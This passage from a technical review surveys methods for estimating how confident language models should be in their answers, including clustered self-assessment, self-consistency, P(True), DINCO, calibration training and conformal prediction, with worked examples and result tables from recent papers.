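Xu and colleagues also looked for causes by training models on questions about invented entities. When the false answers in the training data agreed with one another, high-confidence errors increased faster than when they varied. Such errors also appeared when the training data contained no deliberate mistakes. For each of these errors, an average of 27 training questions had similar wording and the same answer, which suggests that the model had carried an answer over from one question to another. Removing the most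 similar training questions cut high-confidence errors from 0.7% to 0.1% of answers.

On difficult questions, agreement among a model's samples can be almost useless as a sign that an answer is correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had drawn from GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples for each question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases. In those cases the shared answer was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 52% for the majority answer across all cases.

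On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tested them, even though the participants wrote their own prompts. Some of this agreement depended more on the options' letters than on their content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the content of GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same on only 56% of them. A few questions may also have wrong answer keys.

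A second model may repeat the first one's mistake. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of 46 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about 5 expected by chance. The result was similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 matched on 6 of 12 shared errors, which could be chance. Ding describes this comparison as exploratory, but it suggests that agreement between models from different companies is weaker evidence than it looks.

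### Common misconceptions

If a model repeats an error because its training text repeats it, asking the model to check its answer may not help. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared self-checking on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, and on the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Each model chose the option whose text had the highest average log-probability per token. Phalod scored confidence in that option in two ways, by its probability after a softmax over the averages and by the self-check, a form of P(True). The table gives the AUROCs.

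| Model | Science, option probability | Science, self-check | Misconceptions, option probability | Misconceptions, self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.608 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.494 |

Self-checking helps Qwen-7B a lot on science questions but only a little on questions about misconceptions. If a user wanted an error rate of at most 10%, the self-check would let Qwen-7B answer 46% of the science questions but only 0.3% of the misconception questions. TinyLlama's self-check is worse than guessing on misconceptions because it usually gives the wrong answer the higher score.

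The large gain on science is partly due to a weak baseline. Using the total log-probability of each option instead of the average gave Qwen-7B an AUROC of 0.753 on science and 0.742 on misconceptions, without a second call to the model. The misconceptions score was higher than the self-check's.

Phalod warns against treating the contrast as proof that self-checking fails on one type of error, because the two question sets differ in other ways. The models are also small. Still, the results fit Xu and colleagues' finding that models asked to reconsider an answer were more likely to stand by a high-confidence error than by other errors.

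### When every sample agrees

Clustered self-assessment depends on the same kind of judgment. When all the samples agree, the list contains only the greedy answer and "None of the above". If other tokens have negligible probability, the score becomes

score = 1 / (1 + exp(z_N − z_A))

where z_A is the logit of the greedy answer's letter and z_N that of "None of the above". With logits of 5 and 2.5, as in the earlier Eiffel Tower example, "Sydney" scores 0.92. Only a higher logit for "None of the above" can lower the score, and the base models that Kadavath and colleagues tested chose that option too rarely.

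If a single sample added "Canberra" to the list with a logit of 6, the score for "Sydney" would fall from 0.92 to 0.26. But if the model produces "Canberra" in 5% of its samples, eight further samples have only a 34% chance of including it, and sixteen have a 56% chance. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, going from eight samples to sixteen raised AUROC by at most 0.005, so extra samples apparently help detect few errors in this way.

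The method still has an advantage over measures of agreement, which give every unanimous answer the same score and so have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 among such answers. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports separate results for questions whose samples all fell into one cluster. It scores answers by the average logits of their tokens. Ma and colleagues expected the overall level of the logits to be higher on familiar material. Softmax discards that level, since logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0.

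| Model and questions | Unanimous answers that were wrong | AUROC of the logit score among them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese SimpleQA | 44% | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 25% | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B, Chinese SimpleQA | 23% | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B, TriviaQA | 14% | 0.658 |

Repeated errors are therefore common even on ordinary trivia, and these models show a weak internal sign of them. Ma and colleagues concede that training doesn't directly fix the scale of the logits, so a better signal may exist, possibly the probability of "None of the above". Ren and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.726 from that probability on TruthfulQA, but the figure covers all the questions, not just those where the samples all agree.

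Cao and colleagues don't report results by number of clusters. Doing so would show how many of the unanimous answers were wrong and whether the method scored those lower than the correct ones. An AUROC near 0.5 on the unanimous answers would mean that the method's advantage comes entirely from questions on which the samples disagree. The average score of the wrong unanimous answers would show how much confidence the method assigns to repeated errors. They could calculate all of this from the clusters and grades they already have.

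The overall AUROC sets a lower limit on the AUROC among unanimous answers:

AUROC (unanimous) ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC (all)) / u

Here u is the share of all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer in which both are unanimous. If 80% of the correct answers and 25% of the wrong ones are unanimous, u is 0.20. Qwen2.5-32B's overall AUROC of 0.940 on TriviaQA would then imply an AUROC of at least 0.70 among unanimous answers, which would be a good result. But if only 12% of the wrong answers are unanimous, that minimum drops to about 0.38. On Natural Questions, where the overall AUROC is 0.850, the minimum is 0.25 even if u is 0.20. The published results are therefore compatible with anything from useful detection of repeated errors to none.

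### Combining measures that flag different questions

If agreement among samples and a model's own judgment fail on different questions, using both should catch more errors. Chen and colleagues listed the QASC questions on which Qwen2.5-32B was most uncertain by each of three measures. They compared the lists in pairs by Jaccard similarity, the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The last row of the table gives the similarity expected for two random lists.

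| Measures | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and P(True) | 0.080 | 0.159 | 0.229 |
| Semantic entropy and EigV | 0.134 | 0.166 | 0.266 |
| EigV and P(True) | 0.224 | 0.319 | 0.404 |
| Two random lists | 0.053 | 0.111 | 0.176 |

A similarity of 0.080 means that two lists of 100 questions share about 15, when chance would give about 10. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the measures are unreliable. It also counts against their claim that the measures all assess the same thing, because if they did, semantic entropy and P(True) would flag many of the same questions.

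The low overlap is only a weak reason to try combining the two measures. Their lists would also differ if one measure were mostly noise, and combining a good measure with noise makes it worse. This is a real possibility here, because semantic entropy overlaps less with EigV than P(True) does, even though semantic entropy and EigV both compare samples. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the flagged answers were wrong. The lists also cover only the most uncertain answers, while repeated errors are among those that look most certain.

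Xu and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and question set. The table shows the share of errors above the threshold in four of them.

| Model and questions | Self-consistency | P(True) | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 20.1% | 35.3% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, TriviaQA | 53.2% | 77.8% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, TriviaQA | 41.9% | 71.9% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, Natural Questions | 21.7% | 82.8% | 31.3% |

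The combination beat both measures in six of the ten cases. When Xu and colleagues replaced each score with its rank among all the answers before combining them, it beat both in all ten, probably because ranking spreads out the P(True) scores, which crowd near 1. Ding tried averaging ranks on 50 GPQA questions. ECE fell to 0.13, from 0.30 for self-consistency alone, but the correlation with correctness stayed about the same, and 50 questions are too few for a firm conclusion.

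Averaging the raw scores can do harm, particularly when the model repeats an error. If every sample is "Sydney", self-consistency is 1, so a P(True) of 0.3 gives an average of 0.65, and a user with a threshold of 0.5 would accept the answer. Taking the lower score would give 0.3. The same rule could combine self-consistency with clustered self-assessment without extra computation, since both use the same samples. Users would check more correct answers, and the rule would still miss a repeated error that the model also rates as true.

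## Questions with several right answers, and long answers

The method can score a right answer too low when a question has several right answers, just as it can score a repeated error too high. In the multiple-choice prompt, the model must select "the one correct answer". Suppose the question is "Name a country that borders France", the greedy answer is "Spain" and some samples are "Germany". If the NLI model labels the two as contradictory, they become competing options, although both are right. The table shows the scores when every country or city has a logit of 5 and "None of the above" has 2.5.

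| Question | Options besides "None of the above" | Score of the greedy answer | "None of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country that borders France | Spain | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| A country that borders France | Spain, Germany | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| A country that borders France | All eight neighbours in Europe | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| The capital of Australia | Canberra, Sydney | 0.48 | 0.04 |

Ren and colleagues described this splitting of probability in 2023. A user with a threshold of 0.5 would reject "Spain" in the second row and "Canberra" in the last. In the last row the model is uncertain between a right answer and a wrong one, while in the second row it has two right answers. The probabilities are identical, so the user can't tell the two cases apart from them.

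The loose merging rule may sometimes prevent the split. Naming Spain doesn't contradict naming Germany, so an ideal NLI model would label the pair neutral and the two answers would merge. But a real model may label two different country names a contradiction. Cao and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that no formula can solve the problem if it uses only the probabilities a model gives to its answers. They distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is present whenever several answers are valid. They measure the lack of knowledge as the gap between the true distribution of answers, p*, and the model's distribution, p:

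KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ p*(y) ln [p*(y) / p(y)]

If a model divides its probability equally between two answers, the gap depends on whether both are valid. It is 0 if they are equally valid and ln 2, or about 0.69, if only one is valid. More generally, for any distribution over K answers, one possible truth makes the gap 0 and another makes it at least ln K.

In their experiments, existing measures did little better than guessing on questions with several answers. But the standard was strict, because it compared the model's answers with a true distribution. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", that distribution was estimated as 35% heat, 36% fuel and 29% oxygen, based on how often each answer occurred with the topic in text. A model that always said "heat" would always give a right answer, which is all most users want, but it would be infinitely far from this distribution.

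### How much confidence falls

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured the distortion on 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers. The questions cover six subjects, including awards, rivers and political offices. Most follow a template such as "Name one person who received this award between these two years", so the researchers could add right answers by widening the range of years without changing the rest of the wording. They tested 15 confidence measures on chat-tuned models from four families. The table gives average confidence for Llama 3.1 70B.

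| | One right answer | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were correct | 48.0% | 55.4% | 59.9% | 61.7% |
| Self-consistency | 51.3% | 48.9% | 40.2% | 35.9% |
| P(True) | 79.2% | 79.0% | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| P(True) with other candidates shown | 88.1% | 87.8% | 87.1% | 87.8% |
| Verbalized confidence | 94.8% | 94.7% | 93.1% | 92.3% |

Self-consistency goes from 3 points too high to 26 points too low. P(True) is too high throughout but hardly changes, because its probability isn't split among the right answers. Self-consistency fell nearly three times as much for the 70B model as for the 8B version. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's broader knowledge, which lets it produce more of the right answers, so its samples agree less.

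Their correction, semantic confidence aggregation (SCA), adds up the probabilities of all 20 sampled answers instead of looking at the most common one:

confidence = Σ p(sampled answer)

SCA's gains are modest. On a mixture of all four kinds of question, SCA had an AUROC of 0.767 with Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 0.753 for self-consistency and 0.667 for P(True). On questions with one right answer, SCA and self-consistency were about equal, at 0.805 and 0.802. With Qwen2.5-32B, P(True) did best on the full mixture, at 0.770.

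The formula may explain why SCA doesn't help more. It counts repeated samples, so the sum can exceed 1. If one answer has a probability of 0.9 and comes up 18 times, the sum is about 16.2. If two right answers have a probability of 0.45 each and come up nine times each, the sum is about 8.1, so splitting the probability between them still halves the score. Counting each distinct answer once would give 0.9 in both cases, which seems closer to the aim. But "Canberra" and "Sydney" would still get the same total as "Spain" and "Germany", and the user couldn't tell from the total whether the answer on the screen is right.

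Wang and colleagues didn't test clustered self-assessment. A developer who expects many "name one" questions could keep the method's list of candidate answers but ask the model about each one separately. "Spain" and "Germany" could then both score 0.9. But Davidson and colleagues found that models asked about each answer separately may also accept two answers that can't both be true.

### Ambiguous questions

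A question can also have several right answers because it can be read in several ways. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) give an example in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*: "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" Both "dyslexia" and "anagram" are valid answers. They cite a finding that more than half of the queries in Natural Questions are ambiguous, and put the share in TriviaQA at about 16%. Ambiguity may therefore be one reason clustered self-assessment had lower AUROCs on Natural Questions, although those questions may also be harder for other reasons.

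Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested six uncertainty measures on five models. On clear questions, errors were rare when uncertainty was low and common when it was high. On ambiguous questions, the error rate was similar whether uncertainty was low or high. Adding information about ambiguity made errors easier to predict, but it is hard to tell from sampled answers which questions are ambiguous. With Llama 3.1 8B, the number of semantic clusters identified ambiguous questions with an AUROC of only 0.54, compared with 0.73 for a classifier trained on the model's internal states. A long list of options is therefore a poor sign that a question has several readings.

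Semantic entropy can be less effective at picking out bad answers when questions are vague or have several right answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares 539 sets of three matched questions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer without clarification. Its main measure is the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if discarding the most uncertain answers works no better than discarding at random and 1 if it removes the worst answers first. Averaged over five models, semantic entropy scored 0.589 on the single-answer questions, 0.429 on those with several answers, and 0.444 on a mix of the vague and single-answer questions.

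The two declines have different causes. When a question had several right answers, the samples disagreed, so correct answers looked doubtful. When a question was vague, the models almost never responded with a clarifying question and instead consistently answered one reading of it, so their answers looked more certain than ordinary wrong answers did. In clustered self-assessment, samples like these would leave only the greedy answer and "None of the above" on the list. In a smaller test, uncertainty measures also got worse for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6.

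Clarifying a question can help identify why the model is uncertain. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) reports that clarification reduced uncertainty most when the cause was ambiguity and least when the model lacked knowledge. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) uses clarified versions of a question to build a set of answers instead of choosing one. Its example is the question of South Africa's capital, which has three valid answers depending on the branch of government. A program could run clustered self-assessment on each clarified version, so that the model would not have to choose among Pretoria, Cape Town and Bloemfontein, but each version would need its own samples.

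### Dates and levels of detail

A worked example in Cao and colleagues' Natural Questions prompt asks when the television show *Real Time with Bill Maher* comes back, and gives the answer "November 9, 2018". That answer was correct for only a few weeks. Samples for such a question may give return dates from different years, each correct at some time, which would form competing options. An outdated answer can also be an error that the model repeats across samples. Adding the date to the question removes the ambiguity, but doesn't give the model information from after its training.

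Differences in detail cause less trouble because the merging rule usually handles them. "Yorkshire" is an accepted answer to the TriviaQA question of where in England Judi Dench was born. "York" is also right and more precise, and it would share an option with "Yorkshire", as "Paris" does with "France". Merging is risky when the greedy answer is precise but wrong. If the greedy answer is "Leeds", a sampled answer of "Yorkshire" can merge with it, and the model can then no longer choose the vaguer, true answer over "Leeds".

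A method can also lose accuracy when an answer is true but very vague. It is reasonable for the model to give "Northern England" a high probability, since the answer is true, but the grading instructions count a partly correct answer as false.

### Why paragraphs are harder

A paragraph can contain true and false claims, and a single score doesn't show the reader which to check. If the score means the chance that everything in the paragraph is true, it will also be low for most good paragraphs. With 25 independent claims, each 95% likely to be right, that chance is

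0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28

Clustering by mutual entailment also works badly for paragraph-length answers, because two paragraphs rarely have exactly the same content. Cao and colleagues' looser rule would merge two paragraphs that contain different facts, but should separate them if they conflict on a single date. If every paragraph contains an error, the right choice is "None of the above", even if the errors are small.

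The XSum experiment is a limited test of this. Clustered self-assessment had its largest lead over other measures there, but each summary was one sentence long and contained few claims. The model could also compare the summaries with the article when it chose among them, whereas a model that writes a biography from memory has no source text to check. The model was told to choose "the one correct summary", although an article has many. Two summaries that contain different facts may well be merged as neutral, which would reduce the harm, but the paper doesn't report how many options the lists contained.

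### Scoring one claim at a time

For longer text, researchers usually split an answer into claims, score each claim and, if they need an overall score, average the results. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared ways of doing this on 500 biographies and 400 texts about science and geography. Five models each wrote every text once and then ten more times, and a language model checked the claims against Wikipedia. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models for the best version of each approach.

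| Approach | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether the other ten texts entail the claim | 0.724 to 0.794 | 0.669 to 0.718 |
| Turn the claim into a question and compare new answers | 0.618 to 0.654 | 0.555 to 0.590 |
| Check whether the other texts entail a whole sentence | 0.652 to 0.716 | 0.565 to 0.670 |

The simplest way of scoring claims did about as well as more complicated ones based on networks of claims. When Bouchard and colleagues used it to remove the lower-scoring half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. The scores were less accurate as probabilities, since few methods had an ECE below 0.1.

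Turning claims into questions did badly partly because it creates questions with several right answers. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". A model asked for her profession could also answer "comedian" or "writer", and the disagreement would count against a true claim. The question "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" contains the answer, so it doesn't suit a method that compares freely written answers.

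Clustered self-assessment could be extended to single claims, though no published experiment seems to have tried it. Suppose a biography states that Adam Kalai completed his dissertation in 2002. A program could turn this into a question, sample further answers, cluster them and list the original claim first:

> Question: In which year did Adam Kalai complete his dissertation?
> Choices:
> (A) 2002
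> (B) 2001
> (C) 2005
> (D) None of the above

The probability of A would be the score for this claim only, and each of the other claims in the biography would have its own score. The correct year is 2001, so this claim should get a low score. For "Katherine Ryan was an actor", P(True) would work better, because her other professions shouldn't lower the score for this one.

With eight samples per claim, each claim would need one call to write the question, eight to answer it and one to choose among the answers, so a text of 25 claims would need about 250 calls. Taking the competing years from other sampled biographies would need fewer calls, but some of those biographies may not mention the dissertation. Wang and Stengel-Eskin have tested a related idea on biographies, comparing claims with invented alternatives.

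### Tasks with many steps

Language models increasingly work as agents that plan, search, run programs and act on the results. A confidence score for each step doesn't give the chance that the whole task succeeds. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a well-calibrated score of 0.9. If errors are independent, all ten steps are right 35% of the time. If errors always occur together, the figure is 90%. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that real errors are linked, because each step builds on the agent's earlier output.

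They also measured calibration at several points during tasks of up to 50 steps, using four models. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline based only on the number of steps taken. Averaging over all the points hid overconfidence that appeared late in the task. Some of the uncertainty comes from tools and websites that return wrong or changing information, which a model can't detect by judging its own answers.

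A developer could use clustered self-assessment at a single step of an agent's task, with possible next actions as the options. But an agent looking for a faulty line of code might reasonably start by running the tests or by reading the error log, and if the prompt asked for the one correct action, the model would divide the probability between them.

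## Other ways to obtain calibrated confidence

Clustered self-assessment shows the model all its candidate answers at once. In the closest rival method, Wang and Stengel-Eskin's distractor-normalized coherence (DINCO), the model judges each answer in a separate prompt, and the score for the main answer depends on how readily the model also accepts the alternatives.

### Dividing by the total

A model that knows little about a topic tends to accept whatever claim it is shown, which Wang and Stengel-Eskin call suggestibility. In their example, a model that knows nothing about the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan gives a probability of 60% to his birth in 1980 and, in another prompt, 60% to his birth in 1990. Only one of these can be true, so a total of 120% shows that the figures are too high. DINCO divides the confidence in the main answer by this total, then averages the result with self-consistency:

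N(a) = f(a) / max(1, f(a) + Σ w(b) f(b))

DINCO score = ½ N(a) + ½ S(a)

Here f is the model's confidence in an answer when shown that answer alone, usually P(True). The sum runs over the alternatives b, each with a weight w between 0 and 1, and S is self-consistency.

Suppose the model gives 0.9 to the main answer and 0.6 to each of two incompatible alternatives. The total is 2.1, so N is 0.9/2.1, or about 0.43. If 80% of the samples agree with the main answer, the final score is 0.61. The max in the formula stops the division from raising low scores. With 0.3 for the main answer and 0.1 for each alternative, the total is 0.5, and N stays at 0.3. Every candidate can therefore keep a low score, which serves the same purpose as "None of the above" in a multiple-choice question.

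An NLI model supplies the weights, which are smaller for alternatives that repeat each other or don't contradict the main answer. For example, one TriviaQA question is about what Carla kept in her cello case in the film *The Living Daylights*. Qwen3-8B answered "A gun" with a P(True) of 1.00, but it gave almost the same score to "A jar of pickles" and "A jar of pickled gherkins". The two pickle answers counted half each, and "A secret weapon" hardly counted because it is compatible with a gun. The weighted total was 5.91, so N was 0.17. The reference answer is "A machine gun", so 0.17 is arguably too low, but low confidence was clearly warranted. Without the weights, the ECE of N on TriviaQA rose from 0.171 to 0.358.

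DINCO finds its alternatives by beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial answers in parallel and so produces different answers. This could help with repeated errors, because beam search may find "Canberra" even when every sample is "Sydney". If the model gives each answer a confidence of 0.9, N is 0.5. But self-consistency is still 1, and the final score is the average of the two, 0.75. When all the samples agree, the final score is therefore at least 0.5, however low N is.

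### Judging answers together or separately

Cao and colleagues show the options together so that the model can compare them. Wang and Stengel-Eskin object that a model giving percentages in a single prompt can make them add up to 100% by simple arithmetic, whether or not it knows the answer. The softmax over option letters also forces the total to 100%. Judging each answer separately lets the total vary, which makes it informative. When Qwen3-8B judged ten candidates for each TriviaQA question, the total was higher on average for questions it had answered wrongly.

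The "None of the above" option partly addresses this objection, because the other options' probabilities only have to add up to what remains after it takes its share. A model that doesn't know the answer can also spread its probability evenly, which gives every answer a low score. The objection is stronger for chat-tuned models, which often put nearly all the probability on one option. If the logits of two options are 10 and 6, the first gets 0.98. Judged separately, the same two answers might get 0.95 and 0.90, and N would be 0.51.

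Judging each answer separately also has a drawback. A model that accepts "Sydney" on its own might reject it when "Canberra" is listed beside it, and the score for "Sydney" could then fall close to 0. Dividing the separate scores by their total would only lower it to about 0.5.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin had Qwen3-8B write a joint list of ten guesses for each TriviaQA question, with a probability for each guess. This did badly, with an AUROC of 0.604 against 0.817 for P(True). But the model wrote the guesses and probabilities in one reply, without clustering, option probabilities or "None of the above", so the result is weak evidence about clustered self-assessment.

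Results that seem to favour joint lists can also mislead. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) gave GPT-4o four options for each SimpleQA question, and its ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037. But one of the options was always correct, and accuracy rose from 35% to 73%. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it was at most about 0.80 without the options and at least 0.70 with them. Most of the improvement therefore came from the rise in accuracy. A list of the model's own answers may not include the right one, so it may not improve calibration as much.

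To settle the disagreement, researchers would have to give one model the same candidates both ways, with "None of the above" on the joint list. Neither group reports such a test.

### How well DINCO works

The table compares DINCO with P(True) and with self-consistency from ten samples. DINCO uses five samples and five alternatives. For biographies, each score applies to a single claim.

| Model and task | ECE: P(True) | ECE: self-consistency | ECE: DINCO | AUROC: P(True) | AUROC: self-consistency | AUROC: DINCO |
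|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, TriviaQA | 0.387 | 0.233 | 0.177 | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.240 | 0.236 | 0.097 | 0.817 | 0.785 | 0.879 |
| Qwen3-32B, TriviaQA | 0.153 | 0.129 | 0.065 | 0.862 | 0.741 | 0.863 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.547 | 0.220 | 0.089 | 0.644 | 0.750 | 0.786 |
| Qwen3-8B, biographies | 0.433 | 0.162 | 0.076 | 0.625 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Gemma-3-4B, biographies | 0.527 | 0.197 | 0.172 | 0.683 | 0.787 | 0.793 |

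DINCO improves calibration more reliably than ranking. With Qwen3-32B it ranked answers no better than P(True), and with GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA the plain probability of the answer text ranked them slightly better than DINCO, at 0.800. Averaging with self-consistency doesn't always help. For Qwen3-1.7B, N alone had an ECE of 0.084, less than half of DINCO's.

More samples don't make self-consistency catch up. With Qwen3-8B, 100 samples took 7.6 times as much computation as DINCO and still gave worse calibration.

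When token probabilities are unavailable, DINCO uses percentages stated by the model and asks it to list alternatives. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, DINCO's ECE was then 0.161 and its AUROC only 0.605, well below that of self-consistency. One question asked how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia. GPT-4.1 answered 2, then judged ten durations in separate prompts. It gave eight of them 100% confidence and the other two 80%. N fell to 0.10, which is reasonable because 2 is wrong and the right answer is 3. But when nearly every percentage is 100, N depends mostly on how many alternatives the model listed, which may explain the low AUROC.

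*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) proposes a competing method and compares it with DINCO. DINCO had the better AUROC on all four models tested, but used about ten times the computation. On a Gemma model, however, DINCO's ECE was 0.408, worse than the 0.256 of plain verbalized confidence. Wang and Stengel-Eskin had reported an ECE of 0.121 for Gemma-3-4B on TriviaQA, so DINCO's calibration may depend heavily on the set-up.

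The published figures don't show whether DINCO or clustered self-assessment is better, because the experiments differed too much. Cao and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.092 for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, while DINCO's was 0.131 for Qwen3-32B. But Wang and Stengel-Eskin used chat-tuned models instead of base ones, 1,000 questions instead of 9,960, a sampling temperature of 1 instead of 0.5, a small Llama model instead of GPT-4.1 as the grader, and different prompts. Even the plain probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.897 in one experiment and 0.792 in the other, a larger difference than clustered self-assessment's lead over its best rival on either question set.

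### Training a model to report its confidence

Developers who can retrain a model can reward it for accurate confidence. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used reinforcement learning with this reward for an answer given with confidence p:

reward = 2p − p² if the answer is correct, and −p² if it is wrong

If the model states a confidence p and its answer has a probability q of being correct, the average reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. When q is 0.6, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while stating 0.9 earns 0.27. On factual questions, training reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.383 to 0.049 and left accuracy about the same, at 36%. The share of the model's errors that came with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 89% to 4%.

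Such training can fail to spread the scores out. In their work on reasoning models, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with an equivalent reward. Its accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on a hard test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower. This happens because reinforcement learning uses only the rewards for outputs the model actually produces. If the model almost never writes "30%", training can rarely reinforce that answer, even where it would earn more.

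Wang and colleagues therefore trained the model on examples spread evenly over the confidence scale before starting reinforcement learning. The target confidence for each example is the average of two numbers: the share of attempts at that question that were correct, and the attempt's own score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If 20 of 50 attempts were correct, a correct one gets a target of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2. This reduced ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics. On other kinds of question, including trivia, ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.182, which is still a large error. Four other reward methods had similar errors outside mathematics, so a user can't assume that trained confidence carries over to a new subject.

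Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, don't train the model to state a number. They reward it for giving right answers consistently and wrong ones inconsistently, so that agreement among its samples becomes a better sign of truth. The model answers each training question eight times. Each attempt earns one point if it is correct, plus a weighted bonus:

bonus = share of the other attempts that agree, if the answer is correct

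bonus = 1 − that share, if the answer is wrong

Suppose five attempts give Canberra, two give Sydney and one gives Melbourne. The bonus is 4/7 for each Canberra answer, 6/7 for each Sydney answer and 1 for the Melbourne answer. With a weight of 1, a Canberra answer still earns the most in total, but a wrong answer earns less if another attempt repeats it.

After training, Yu and colleagues converted semantic entropy into a confidence score. Across four question sets, three of which the training hadn't used, average ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.108 for a Llama model, from 0.259 to 0.111 for a Qwen model and from 0.201 to 0.130 for a Mistral model. AUROC rose by 0.06 to 0.09. A method that rewards stated confidence calibrated the Mistral model almost as well, with an ECE of 0.133, but cut its accuracy on TriviaQA from 68% to 55%.

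This approach acts directly on repeated errors, but its training compares the eight attempts with one another. If all eight are "Sydney", they earn the same reward and the comparison provides no training signal. If training did make wrong answers more varied, clustered self-assessment should improve too, because more of its lists would contain a competing answer.

### Correcting scores with checked answers

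A developer who can't retrain the model can still correct its scores with temperature scaling, which Kumaran and colleagues used. The developer chooses the softmax temperature T that makes the option probabilities best fit a set of checked answers. The sampled answers stay the same. With T at 2, "Paris" in the earlier Eiffel Tower example scores 0.53 instead of 0.79.

The correction can change how answers to different questions rank by confidence. At the same T, a score of 0.92 becomes 0.77 if one other option holds the remaining probability, but 0.66 if three others share it equally. AUROC can therefore go up or down. A developer who wants to keep the ranking can fit a rising curve to the final scores instead.

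Calibration error becomes a poor way to choose between methods once all the scores are well calibrated. The Brier score can be split into parts that show what remains:

Brier = calibration error − resolution + outcome variance

Calibration error here is the average squared gap between scores and accuracy within each band. Resolution measures how far accuracy in each band departs from overall accuracy, so a constant forecast has none. Outcome variance depends only on overall accuracy. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.036 for stated confidence and 0.043 for agreement among samples, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. The comparison is rough because the two scores covered partly different questions.

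A correction also depends on conditions staying the same. In Tran's conversations, the ECE of a score based on the answer's likelihood rose from 0.23 to 0.41 after the user argued for a false alternative, while the ECE of P(True) barely changed. A developer who had fitted a correction to the likelihood score on first answers would have needed another for answers given after the user's argument.

Conformal prediction uses checked answers to choose a cut-off that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, apply it to a score based on semantic entropy. They take the checked questions that the model answered correctly and set the cut-off so that a share 1 − α of them falls below it. The system then answers new questions below the cut-off and abstains on the rest. If the new questions come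 from the same source as the checked ones, then

P(answer accepted | answer correct) ≥ 1 − α

The theorem doesn't limit the error rate among accepted answers, although the paper's abstract describes the guarantee that way. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. With α at 0.1, the system should accept about 540 of the right answers. If the score is useless, it will also accept about 360 of the 400 wrong ones, and 40% of the accepted answers will be wrong. In Karimi and colleagues' experiments the error rate was 8.8% at that setting because the score was good, not because of the theorem. To guarantee a limit on the error rate, the cut-off would have to be chosen using the wrong answers as well as the right ones.

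Karimi and colleagues also raise the uncertainty of answers whose clusters look fragile. In their example, nine sampled answers are Sydney and one is Canberra. The adjustment raises the uncertainty from 0.55 to 0.62, above the cut-off of 0.58, so the system abstains. It works by multiplying the odds of uncertainty, which leaves an uncertainty of 0 unchanged, so the system still accepts Sydney when all ten samples agree on it.

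### Evidence from outside the model

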